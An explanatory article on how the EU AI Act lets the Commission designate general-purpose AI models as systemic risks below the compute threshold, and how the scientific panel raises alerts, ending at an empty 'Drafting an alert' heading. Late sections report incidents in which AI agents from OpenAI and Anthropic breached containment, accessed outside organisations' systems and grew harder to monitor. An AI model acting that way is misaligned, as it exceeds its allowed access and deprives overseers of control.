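# Designating AI models as systemic risks by judgment and expert alert, outside numeric thresholds

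## What designation does and why numeric thresholds leave gaps

Designation is a formal decision that places a named firm or model in a legal category with extra duties. Financial authorities designate banks whose failure would hurt many countries at once, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates the largest digital platforms. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, extends the practice to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every provider of such a model has some duties under the Act, and providers of models with systemic risk have additional ones.

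A model usually enters the systemic-risk class because the computation used to train it passes a threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities. They must have a significant effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to things like public health, security and fundamental rights, and they must be able to spread at scale. The Commission describes them more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

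### What changes after designation

In November 2023, Bank of Communications, a large state-owned Chinese lender, became a global systemically important bank, or G-SIB. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities across the G20 economies, publishes the list of G-SIBs each November. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervision, writes the scoring method and releases details of the scoring alongside the list (Basel Committee, 2025). According to the FSB's *2023 list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs)* (2023), based on end-2022 data, Bank of Communications had moved above the cut-off.

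The next day the bank could do business as before, but it now had a deadline to meet new requirements. From 1 January 2025 it had to hold additional common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, equal to 1.0% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, weighted by risk). A bank with €1 trillion of such assets would have to hold an additional €10 billion. G-SIBs must also be able to absorb further losses if they fail, plan for their own orderly failure, and meet stricter expectations on risk management, data and internal controls.

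Supervisors review the label every year. Under the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), a higher capital requirement takes effect in the January fourteen months after the list, while a lower one applies immediately unless the national authority delays it. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reported that Bank of Communications was still in the lowest band in the list of 25 November 2026. Other banks moved, and Walker (2026), in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, put BNP Paribas's new surcharge at 2% and MUFG's at 1%.

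Designation adds to an AI provider's duties. Suppose a mid-sized company sells a general-purpose model whose training stayed just under the threshold. The company already has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Once the Commission designates the model, *Article 55* of the Act also requires the company to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, and track and report serious incidents. The remaining duty, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), is to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. Article 55 has no equivalent of the bank's fourteen months of notice, and the burden it places on the company is testing, security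 work and staff time rather than a capital charge.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give a later date, 2 August 2027, for models that were already on the market when the duties began. In the first year, providers were legally required to notify the Commission of their most advanced models, among other duties, but the Commission could not fine them for failing to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers now in force: the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

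The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, does this work. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises it and can alert it to systemic risks. The panel was appointed in June 2026 and first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By then, its members had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which models breached containment.

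### Training compute and the 10^25 presumption

The Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes. Capabilities are hard to measure, and legislators wanted something they could count. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical values inside it, using a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

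A common estimate for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data comes to

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

This model falls a tenth short of the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and put it over the threshold, although few users would probably notice a difference.

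The law presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, so the period can start before training ends (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 52 AI Act*). The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

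A numeric threshold understandably appealed to the drafters. It is easy to check, because a developer can estimate its training compute from its own plans before training starts, and an official can repeat the calculation from the developer's records. It is also predictable, so a company that wants to stay below the threshold knows how large its training run can be. Finally, it is hard to dispute, because lawyers can argue for months about whether a model is dangerous but have much less room to argue about a multiplication. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds reasons specific to computing. A model's training error falls predictably as compute grows, which ties the compute count loosely to ability, and large-scale compute is detectable because it depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain.

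The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the numeric threshold as an initial way to capture the most advanced models, a group that changes as the technology develops. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with benchmarks. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite requests from experts and EU governments. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* now describes the threshold as under review. Raising it would release models that are no longer exceptional, but would also leave more models below it, where they could be designated only by individual decision.

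### Models that a compute count can miss

Some capable models stay below the threshold because their developers trained them efficiently. Better data and methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with fewer operations than before. A developer can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, to keep much of the large model's performance with a fraction of the compute. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model behind it met the test. This rule is harder to apply when a company distils a competitor's model through its public outputs, because the company may not know how much compute the original took.

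Other models become stronger after the main training run. A developer can fine-tune a model by giving it a short extra round of training on specialised data, connect it to software tools, or let it work longer on each question. Working longer uses more inference compute, the computation a finished model needs to produce answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that all of them base duties on training compute and none on inference compute, though it supports using thresholds as an early screen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) questions the underlying assumption that dangerous capabilities arise mainly in training, and warns that the boundary between training and inference may become unreliable for regulators.

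A model of ordinary ability can also matter because many people depend on it. If a phone maker, several banks and a health service all used the same modest model to sort requests and summarise messages, a security flaw in it would affect all their customers at once. Nobody could have predicted this from the number of operations used to train the model. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* leaves some room for such a case, since a model below the threshold can qualify by its capabilities or impact. How much room is debatable, because the Act's definition still ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

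### The two errors

An authority that designates models as systemic risks can designate a harmless model (a needless designation) or fail to designate a dangerous one (a missed designation).

A missed designation mostly harms the public. If a model makes cyberattacks easier, the victims may be hospital patients who have never heard of the provider, and the harm may come long after the authority could have acted. Companies whose products rely on the model suffer too. A needless designation first burdens the provider, which pays for tests, security and reports that prevent nothing. Its customers may also face higher prices or a later release, and the AI Office uses scarce staff time on the wrong model. The provider is much better placed to complain, because it knows exactly what the decision costs and can hire lawyers the same week, while the future victims of a missed designation do not yet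 know they will be harmed.

A little arithmetic helps to show what the choice turns on. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss that the extra duties would prevent if it is, and C the cost of those duties. Designation is worth its cost when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

To take invented figures, if the duties cost €20 million and would prevent a loss of €4 billion, the authority should designate a model when the probability of that loss is above 0.5%. Nobody can estimate either the probability or the preventable loss for a new model with much confidence. The preventable loss is also smaller than the total possible damage, because testing and incident reports reduce a danger without removing it. Someone who thinks the duties achieve little should therefore want few designations, even of models that look worrying.

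Lowering a fixed threshold brings in more harmless models, and raising it leaves out more dangerous ones. To reduce both errors, the authority needs better information about individual models, but even the tests that supply it require choosing which error to risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's safety documentation for its model GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, reasoning that the model could have done the task but declined. This risks crediting the model with abilities it lacks, while counting the refusal as a failure would have risked overlooking abilities it has. Lena considers OpenAI's decision defensible but objects that the documentation does not distinguish it from a purely technical one.

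### Rules and discretion

The classic argument for rules is that companies can read them in advance, plan around them, and expect the same treatment as their competitors. Outsiders can check whether the authority followed the rule, which makes it harder for the authority to hide favouritism or quietly back down. Officials also don't need deep expertise or unusual courage to apply a numeric rule to a powerful firm, because the threshold determines the outcome. Most of the effort goes into writing the rule, so rules work best when many similar cases will follow.

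The classic argument for discretion is that legislators can write rules using only what they know at the time. Any simple rule will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss others it should cover, and the mismatch grows as technology changes. Companies also adapt to a published number. A developer can stop training just below it, at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, and make up the difference with better data. An official with discretion can consider the whole model, including facts that no drafter foresaw, and can act before the legislature amends the law. Each decision requires a new assessment, which is easier to accept when cases are few and unlike one another, and mistakes would be serious. The drawback is that the outcome depends on the official's information, competence and independence, and a company may not know whether its model will be designated until the official decides.

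The AI Act combines a numeric threshold for ordinary cases with a power of designation for the rest. Financial regulators have used similar combinations for longer. The Basel Committee's method for banks begins with a score, then allows supervisors to use their judgment to depart from the result if they give reasons. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a council of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can place nonbank financial firms under Federal Reserve supervision. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) cannot designate anyone, but it issues warnings and recommendations on risks to the EU financial system, and recipients of a recommendation must follow it or justify not doing so.

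## Finding the legal route to designate a model below the threshold

An official who suspects that a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk must first check that it is a general-purpose model, because the Commission cannot designate anything else. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A versatile model can exceptionally qualify without meeting these criteria. A model that meets them but performs only a narrow set of tasks does not qualify. The Commission's examples of excluded models include a system trained with 10^24 FLOP to model weather patterns or physical systems. A specialised protein-design model would probably be excluded for the same reason,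 however dangerous it was.

The guidelines, dated 18 July 2025, do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

### Checking the compute figure

A model that is actually above the threshold needs no designation, so the official should first check the provider's compute calculation. Under the guidelines, the provider must count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the computation used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100.

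Take the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters and a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the company used another model of the same size to write 10 trillion tokens of private training text, then kept a tenth of it. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so this step adds

2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model over the threshold. An estimate made in good faith can still fall on the wrong side, because the guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be 1.17 × 10^25. Further training by the same provider also counts towards the same model's total, so a model can cross the threshold after its release.

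The count excludes some of the most relevant computation. A provider that distils a large model into a small one does not have to include the computation used to train the large model, or to run research experiments that only taught its staff how to train more efficiently.

### Classification by evaluation and by decision

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51 gives two conditions under which a model can enter the systemic-risk class even if its compute, correctly counted, is below the threshold. The first, in Article 51(1)(a), is that the model has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with appropriate technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model has such capabilities, and nothing in the wording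 prevents a model below it from having them too. A model that meets this condition enters the class without a Commission decision.

In practice, an official would struggle to rely on Article 51(1)(a) alone. The guidelines leave the choice of evaluation tools to later delegated acts, measures the Commission adopts to supplement or amend parts of a law. Until it adopts one, the Commission recognises only compute-based triggers for the duty to notify. A provider below the threshold could therefore reasonably object that it had not been told which test results would classify its model as a systemic risk.

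Article 51(1)(b) is more practical. It covers a model that the Commission decides, considering the criteria in Annex XIII, has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in point (a). The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 52* allows the Commission to designate such a model when the scientific panel has sent a qualified alert, or ex officio, which means without waiting for one. The same power covers a model above the threshold whose provider had earlier persuaded the Commission to leave it out of the class.

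The last sentence of Article 52(1) separately lets the Commission designate a model that presents systemic risks but has not been notified to it. The guidelines confine this power to providers that should have notified and did not, although the wording could cover almost any model. A provider designated under Article 52(4) must comply from the moment the Commission informs it, whereas one that failed to notify has been bound since its model met the condition and may be fined for the failure.

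The later starting point is a problem for models with openly released weights (parameter values), because anyone can download and run them. The European Commission has acknowledged that the systemic-risk duties may be harder to fulfil after such a release. If an official waits for evidence of widespread use before designating a model, its provider may already have lost control over copies of it.

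The Act also leaves some doubt about what the model must be equivalent to. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, compares it with models captured by the threshold. Article 51(1)(b) refers to point (a), and so to the most advanced models, whose level is expected to rise over time, according to the guidelines. When only a few models exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the two comparisons led to much the same result. With tens of models above the threshold, a smaller model might equal the weakest of them and still be far behind the best. The article prevails over the recital, so the official should aim to show that the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones.

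### Whether wide use is enough

It is harder to tell whether the Commission could designate the modest model in the earlier example, which a phone maker, several banks and a health service share. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or an impact", which suggests that impact alone can qualify. Yet Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model only as presenting systemic risks, which the definition in Article 3(65) ties to high-impact capabilities. In that definition, reach is only one way for such a risk to affect the market. On a strict reading, wide use makes a risk from advanced capabilities worse but does not qualify a model that lacks them.

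The Commission relies on this reasoning in the guidelines to explain why a provider above the threshold can rebut the presumption. The provider of a popular but modest model could quote that passage in its defence.

There are good arguments against the strict reading. Recital 111 treats high-impact capabilities and a significant market impact due to reach as alternatives, although a recital can only help to interpret an article, not override it. The strict reading also makes the words "or an impact" almost redundant, and EU courts generally avoid interpretations that deprive a provision of its effect. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission accepted that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). The European Commission (2025) also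 published a collection of scientific reports to inform its work on the Act, including a study of reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

The wording probably permits designation for impact, but a decision based only on the number of users would be the easiest to challenge. The case would be stronger if the official connected the model's reach with something it can do, for example if the same modest model could also act in users' bank accounts through software tools. In its answers on AI agents, the European Commission states that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designation.

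### Which kind of alert Article 52(4) means

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level (Article 90(1)(a)) or meets the conditions of Article 51 (Article 90(1)(b)). Article 52(4) refers only to the first ground, which is odd because the second is the one about classification. This omission also fits badly with the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, which describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that should possibly be in the systemic-risk class. The guidelines repeat the reference to Article 90(1)(a) without explaining it.

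The drafters may have made a mistake, but they may also have had a reason. A model below the threshold satisfies Article 51(1)(b) only after the Commission has decided that it does. Before then, the panel could hardly suspect that the model already meets that condition, and an alert about a concrete risk would be the natural way to prompt a decision.

The mismatch should rarely change the result, since the Commission can take the panel's evidence and designate the model on its own initiative. It could still matter in court if the Commission presented its decision as a response to an alert that rested only on the second ground. To avoid this problem, the panel can cite both grounds when it has evidence of a concrete risk, or the Commission can state that it would have acted on its own initiative anyway.

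An alert on either ground also gives the Commission a much clearer basis for obtaining access to a model that nobody has yet classified. Its powers to demand information and evaluate models otherwise serve mainly to check compliance and to investigate models already in the systemic-risk class, but after an alert, Article 90(2) allows it to use them to assess the matter the panel raised.

### What "may" leaves to the Commission

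Under Article 52(4), the Commission "may" designate a model. The same article uses "shall" for other tasks, such as rejecting a weak rebuttal from a provider above the threshold and publishing a list of systemic-risk models. This contrast suggests that the Commission can decline to designate even a model that meets the criteria. It might do so because its staff are busy with more capable models, or because the provider has voluntarily agreed to the tests that designation would require. Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the Commission to explain why it has not made one.

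The Commission has less freedom in how it designates a model. It must base the decision on Annex XIII and give reasons, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles the provider to a hearing first. The guidelines describe this hearing for providers whose rebuttals the Commission intends to reject. These providers receive a draft decision in advance and can see their file. The same Charter right should apply to a provider facing designation. Once designated, the provider can request a reassessment.

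No other body can veto the decision. Article 52 does not require the consent of the panel or of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It also gives the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, no right to object to a designation. After an alert, the Commission must inform the Board before it uses its investigative powers, and the AI Office must tell the Board about the measures it takes with those powers.

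Parliament and the Council can object when the Commission changes the rules for all models, but not when it designates a single one. A delegated act that moves the compute threshold or amends Annex XIII takes effect only if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. Designating one model is therefore legally simpler than changing the threshold, and a Commission under pressure to move quickly may be tempted to handle a general problem one model at a time.

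### Amendments and practice up to December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments signed on 8 July 2026, did not change this route. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, does not amend Articles 51, 52 or 90, the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, or Annex XIII. It restates the rules on delegated acts and adds a requirement to give the AI Office adequate resources.

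Another of its changes makes the lack of a deadline in Article 52 more conspicuous. When a national market surveillance authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected infringement by an AI system the Office supervises, the Office must now reply within four months, stating whether it intends to use its powers or giving its reasons for not using them. The legislators did not add a similar duty for alerts from the scientific panel when they amended the law.

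The Commission has also been slow to add detail. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document listed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the items the Commission had de-prioritised for the year. Lexis+ noted that it was unclear whether this ruled out adoption in 2026. The procedural rules that took effect on 10 August govern model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*), not designation. An official preparing a designation therefore has to work from Article 52, the original annex and general EU law.

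The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, but it appears not to have designated any under Article 52(4) by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the scientific panel's first meeting, a new scientific adviser and tools for complaints and whistleblowers, but no designation. The lack of an announcement isn't conclusive, since the published list of systemic-risk models may omit confidential business information, though a designation would be hard to keep secret for long.

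The AI Office's stated approach may partly explain this. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This suits providers that have already notified their models, but is less obviously suited to a company whose model is below the threshold, since it has no systemic-risk duties to discuss until the Commission designates the model.

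### Laws that rely on numbers alone

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use numeric thresholds to define which models they cover. The Californian law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't let any official designate an individual model. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to enact.

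California's law would therefore not cover a small company's distilled model, whatever its test results, until the legislature changed the thresholds. But fixed thresholds make it easier for developers to predict whether the law will apply to them. The EU official has more options, and the right one depends on what the AI Office already knows.

| Facts known | Route available | First formal step |
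|---|---|---|
| A correct count puts the model above 10^25 FLOP, but the provider has not notified it | Presumption in Article 51(2); designation under Article 52(1) | Request the compute records and the missing notification |
| The model is below the threshold, but tests place it among the most advanced | Article 52(4), on equivalent capabilities | Assess it against Annex XIII and send the provider a draft decision |
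| The model has ordinary ability and very wide use | Article 52(4), on equivalent impact, with a higher risk of losing in court | Document its reach and what it can do for those users, then send a draft decision |
| The scientific panel has sent an alert | Article 52(4), following the alert or ex officio | Inform the Board, then request information or access to the model |
| The model is dangerous but performs only a narrow set of tasks | None under Article 52 | Refer the case to the authority responsible for the product or use |
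| Many models below the threshold raise the same concern | Delegated act changing the threshold or Annex XIII | Draft the act and consult national experts |

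## Raising an expert alert about a model

The scientific panel can prompt the Commission to examine a model below the compute threshold by sending the AI Office a qualified alert. Article 90 of the AI Act sets out the grounds for an alert and its minimum contents, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class, but more than half of its members have to support the alert.

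### From a suspicion to a vote

Members can decide to prepare an alert at any time on their own initiative, and the regulation sets no minimum number of members for this. Suppose a member notices that a mid-sized company's distilled model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, does as well as much larger models on published cybersecurity tests. The member can start with the company's documentation, other researchers' results and experiments on the public version of the model.

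The panel can also hold a hearing with outside stakeholders. If at least three members request one, the Chair may ask the Secretariat, the office that supports the panel, to organise it. The participants and conclusions must be public, which lets outsiders check the evidence but also shows the provider what the panel is looking into. A hearing is therefore better suited to a question about many models, such as how much of a model's ability survives distillation, than to a suspicion about a single model.

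Some evidence exists only inside the company, such as training records and unpublished test results. The panel cannot demand these documents itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes this as a way to give the panel the information it needs for its tasks, including alerts. The request must come from a rapporteur, the member who leads a task, and at least a third of the panel's members must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary.

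The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. Even after obtaining the documents, it can withhold them from the panel if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

Members who start an alert themselves may have trouble reaching this stage, because only a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat can make the request, and nothing obliges the Secretariat to appoint one for an alert that the AI Office didn't ask for. The regulation is also inconsistent about who appoints the rapporteur, since one article gives the task to the Commission and another to the Secretariat.

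If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, can read the documents, so the other 57 members have to vote without seeing them. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 of its supporters would rely on their colleagues' account of the most important evidence.

| Step | Support required | Votes with 60 members | Who can still prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | No minimum | None | Nobody |
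| Hold a hearing | Three members | 3 | The Chair or the Secretariat |
| Request company documents | One third of members | 20 | The AI Office, giving reasons |
| Issue the alert | Simple majority of members | 31 | Nobody |
| Investigate the model | No vote by the panel | None | The AI Office |

### What the voting rule favours

The regulation requires a majority of the panel's members, not of the votes cast, so a member who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes against. If t is the share of members who vote and s is the share of those voters who support the alert, it passes only when

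t × s ≥ 31/60 ≈ 0.52.

Suppose five members cannot vote because of conflicts of interest and ten don't reply. Then 31 of the remaining 45, or 69%, must vote in favour. With 40 voters the share rises to 78%, and with 30 even a unanimous vote would fail.

This makes an alert easy to start but hard to finish. It favours suspicions that people from many disciplines can assess, such as those about a well-known model with many published test results, over those that only a few specialists can evaluate. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed eight areas of expertise, from compute measurement to cyber offence. If the members were spread evenly across them, each area would have seven or eight specialists, who would need at least 23 votes from outside their area.

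The preamble to the regulation justifies the majority requirement by the possible implications of an alert for the provider. But an alert creates no duties, which weakens this argument. It only prompts the AI Office to consider investigating, and the provider has a separate right to be heard before any designation. A better argument is that the AI Office has few people to follow up weak alerts. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Office might also take alerts less seriously if a small group could send them without the other members' support.

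Still, requiring a majority of all members is too demanding for an alert based on suspicion, especially when the three members who have read the company's documents may not be allowed to share them. The Commission could amend the regulation to let a third of the members send an alert in urgent cases, as they already can for a document request.

The panel's rules of procedure might also prevent absent members from blocking an alert. The rules must cover voting, including by silence procedure, under which a text normally passes unless members object by a deadline. Members who didn't reply would then help an alert pass. However, it is unclear whether silence could count as a decision by a majority of members, and the panel can adopt its rules only on a proposal from the Secretariat and with its agreement.

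### What happens after the vote

Under Article 90, as published by the European Commission, the panel's alert must at least give a point of contact for the provider, describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and include any other information the panel considers relevant. The article refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", although the purpose of an alert may be to have a model placed in that class. The phrase is probably loose drafting and not an additional condition, since the panel can alert the AI Office about any general-purpose model that gives it reason for suspicion.

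The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which must also let the panel correct, change or withdraw the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, evaluate the model or request measures from the provider. If the Office decides not to, it must close the alert.

The AI Office has some flexibility in meeting the two-week deadline. The two weeks start when the Office receives a complete alert, and an alert is incomplete while the Office is waiting for additional information it has requested. The regulation doesn't limit how often the Office can make such requests. The deadline also applies only to the decision to investigate, not to designation, so the Office could meet it by sending the provider a list of questions. The Commission can still designate a model on its own initiative after an alert about it is closed.

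The regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert from the panel, although it must give them when it refuses the panel's request for company documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help. Recipients of the ESRB's recommendations, by contrast, must justify inaction. The regulation also does not expressly require the AI Office to tell the European Artificial Intelligence Board about an alert on which it decides to do nothing.

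The regulation also does not expressly require anyone to publish an alert. The Secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, while protecting confidential business information, trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests. The European Commission's call for experts lists alerts separately from opinions and recommendations, which suggests that this rule does not cover them, though an alert is arguably a form of opinion. If the panel wanted the public to know its view, it could adopt a recommendation on the model's classification alongside the alert. The publication rule should cover that recommendation, because advising on classification is one of the panel's tasks under the Act.

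If the AI Office investigates, the Secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate the model on its behalf. It must then check whether the appointment would compromise their impartiality in any panel task they already have and, if so, give that task to someone else.

### Independence from companies and from the Commission

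The AI Office decides what to do about alerts and also helps run the body that sends them. Together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, it provides the Secretariat, which organises hearings, appoints rapporteurs and manages conflicts of interest. The Secretariat has no vote on an alert, so it cannot stop one outright, but it can make one much harder to prepare. This matters most when an alert would embarrass the AI Office, for instance after the Office has spent months in friendly talks with a provider and found nothing wrong.

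The pay rules also make the panel likely to work mainly on the AI Office's priorities, even if nobody tries to influence it. According to the European Commission, most of the experts work in academia, and others in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Members receive a fee only as rapporteur or contributor for a task that the AI Office has requested. A professor who spends three weeks of evenings preparing an alert on their own initiative can therefore claim travel expenses but no fee.

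The Commission also controls membership. It appoints the experts for two years and can renew their terms, with no stated criteria for renewal. It appoints the Chair and Vice-Chair after a recommendation from the panel. Under the regulation, it can dismiss members who resign, lose their independence or breach confidentiality. The call for experts also allows it to dismiss members who can no longer contribute effectively to the group's deliberations, which is a vaguer ground. The regulation should prevail if the two conflict, but a member who hopes for a second term might not want to risk a dispute over it.

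The safeguards against company influence are stricter. During their term, members cannot work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Candidates also had to declare their interests from the previous five years, including jobs, consultancy, research funding and expert testimony. They had to declare current investments of more than €10,000 in any relevant company, intellectual property that the panel's work might affect, and relevant interests of close family members. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints.

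The Commission decides whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, the Commission can reject the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from particular votes. The ban on contracts appears to cover only the expert's own contracts. If a company pays a member's institute to test its models, the member would have to declare the support, and the Commission would judge whether it was a problem. Strict exclusions make a majority harder to reach, because excluded members still count towards the 60.

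Members also have some protection against pressure from the Commission. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), they must neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. Their right to start an alert without permission is probably more useful, since officials can't block an alert by declining to request one. But these rules help members who are already determined to act, and do little for a member who is busy, unpaid and unsure whether the AI Office would welcome the work.

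The panel's composition makes it difficult for any one country to dominate. The Commission had to appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each EU or European Economic Area (EEA) country, if suitable candidates applied. EU and EEA nationals also had to fill at least four-fifths of the seats. The published list has 49 such nationals, one more than the minimum, and includes experts from countries such as Canada, China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

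### The panel's record in 2026

The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as Chair and Nicolas Moës as Vice-Chair. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology. They discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, AI systems that improve themselves, and whether humans can still monitor what new models are doing.

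By then the AI Office had already sent its first requests for information. Virkkunen told the meeting that they had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. It sent the requests to these two companies after incidents in the summer in which their AI agents gained access to outside organisations' systems.

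After the special meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to both companies. The European Commission reported that the companies had to describe every instance in which a model breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. Since the first requests had already gone out, the panel's questions probably went into the follow-up. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relayed a report that the Commission had asked the two companies for more details, including about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

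The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and invited them to suggest topics. The members then discussed the scope of the panel's initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Earlier that month, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës had met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and academia, to discuss how the three bodies could work together.

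The panel does not appear to have issued a qualified alert by early December 2026. Neither the Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, nor its account of the November meeting mentions one. The panel could still have issued one, because it can send an alert confidentially and the AI Office can close it without telling the public.

The lack of an alert in these cases is also easy to explain. The AI Office was already investigating, so the panel could contribute questions as an adviser without first finding 31 votes for an alert. This is a sensible use of experts when the authority already knows about the problem, but it is little evidence of whether the panel would warn the Office about a model it had overlooked. An alert would be most valuable in that situation. A small provider below the threshold may have no regular contact with the Office.

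The cases also show that a future alert might face the objection that the Act does not cover testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. An alert about a model already on the market would avoid this dispute.

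### Drafting an alert

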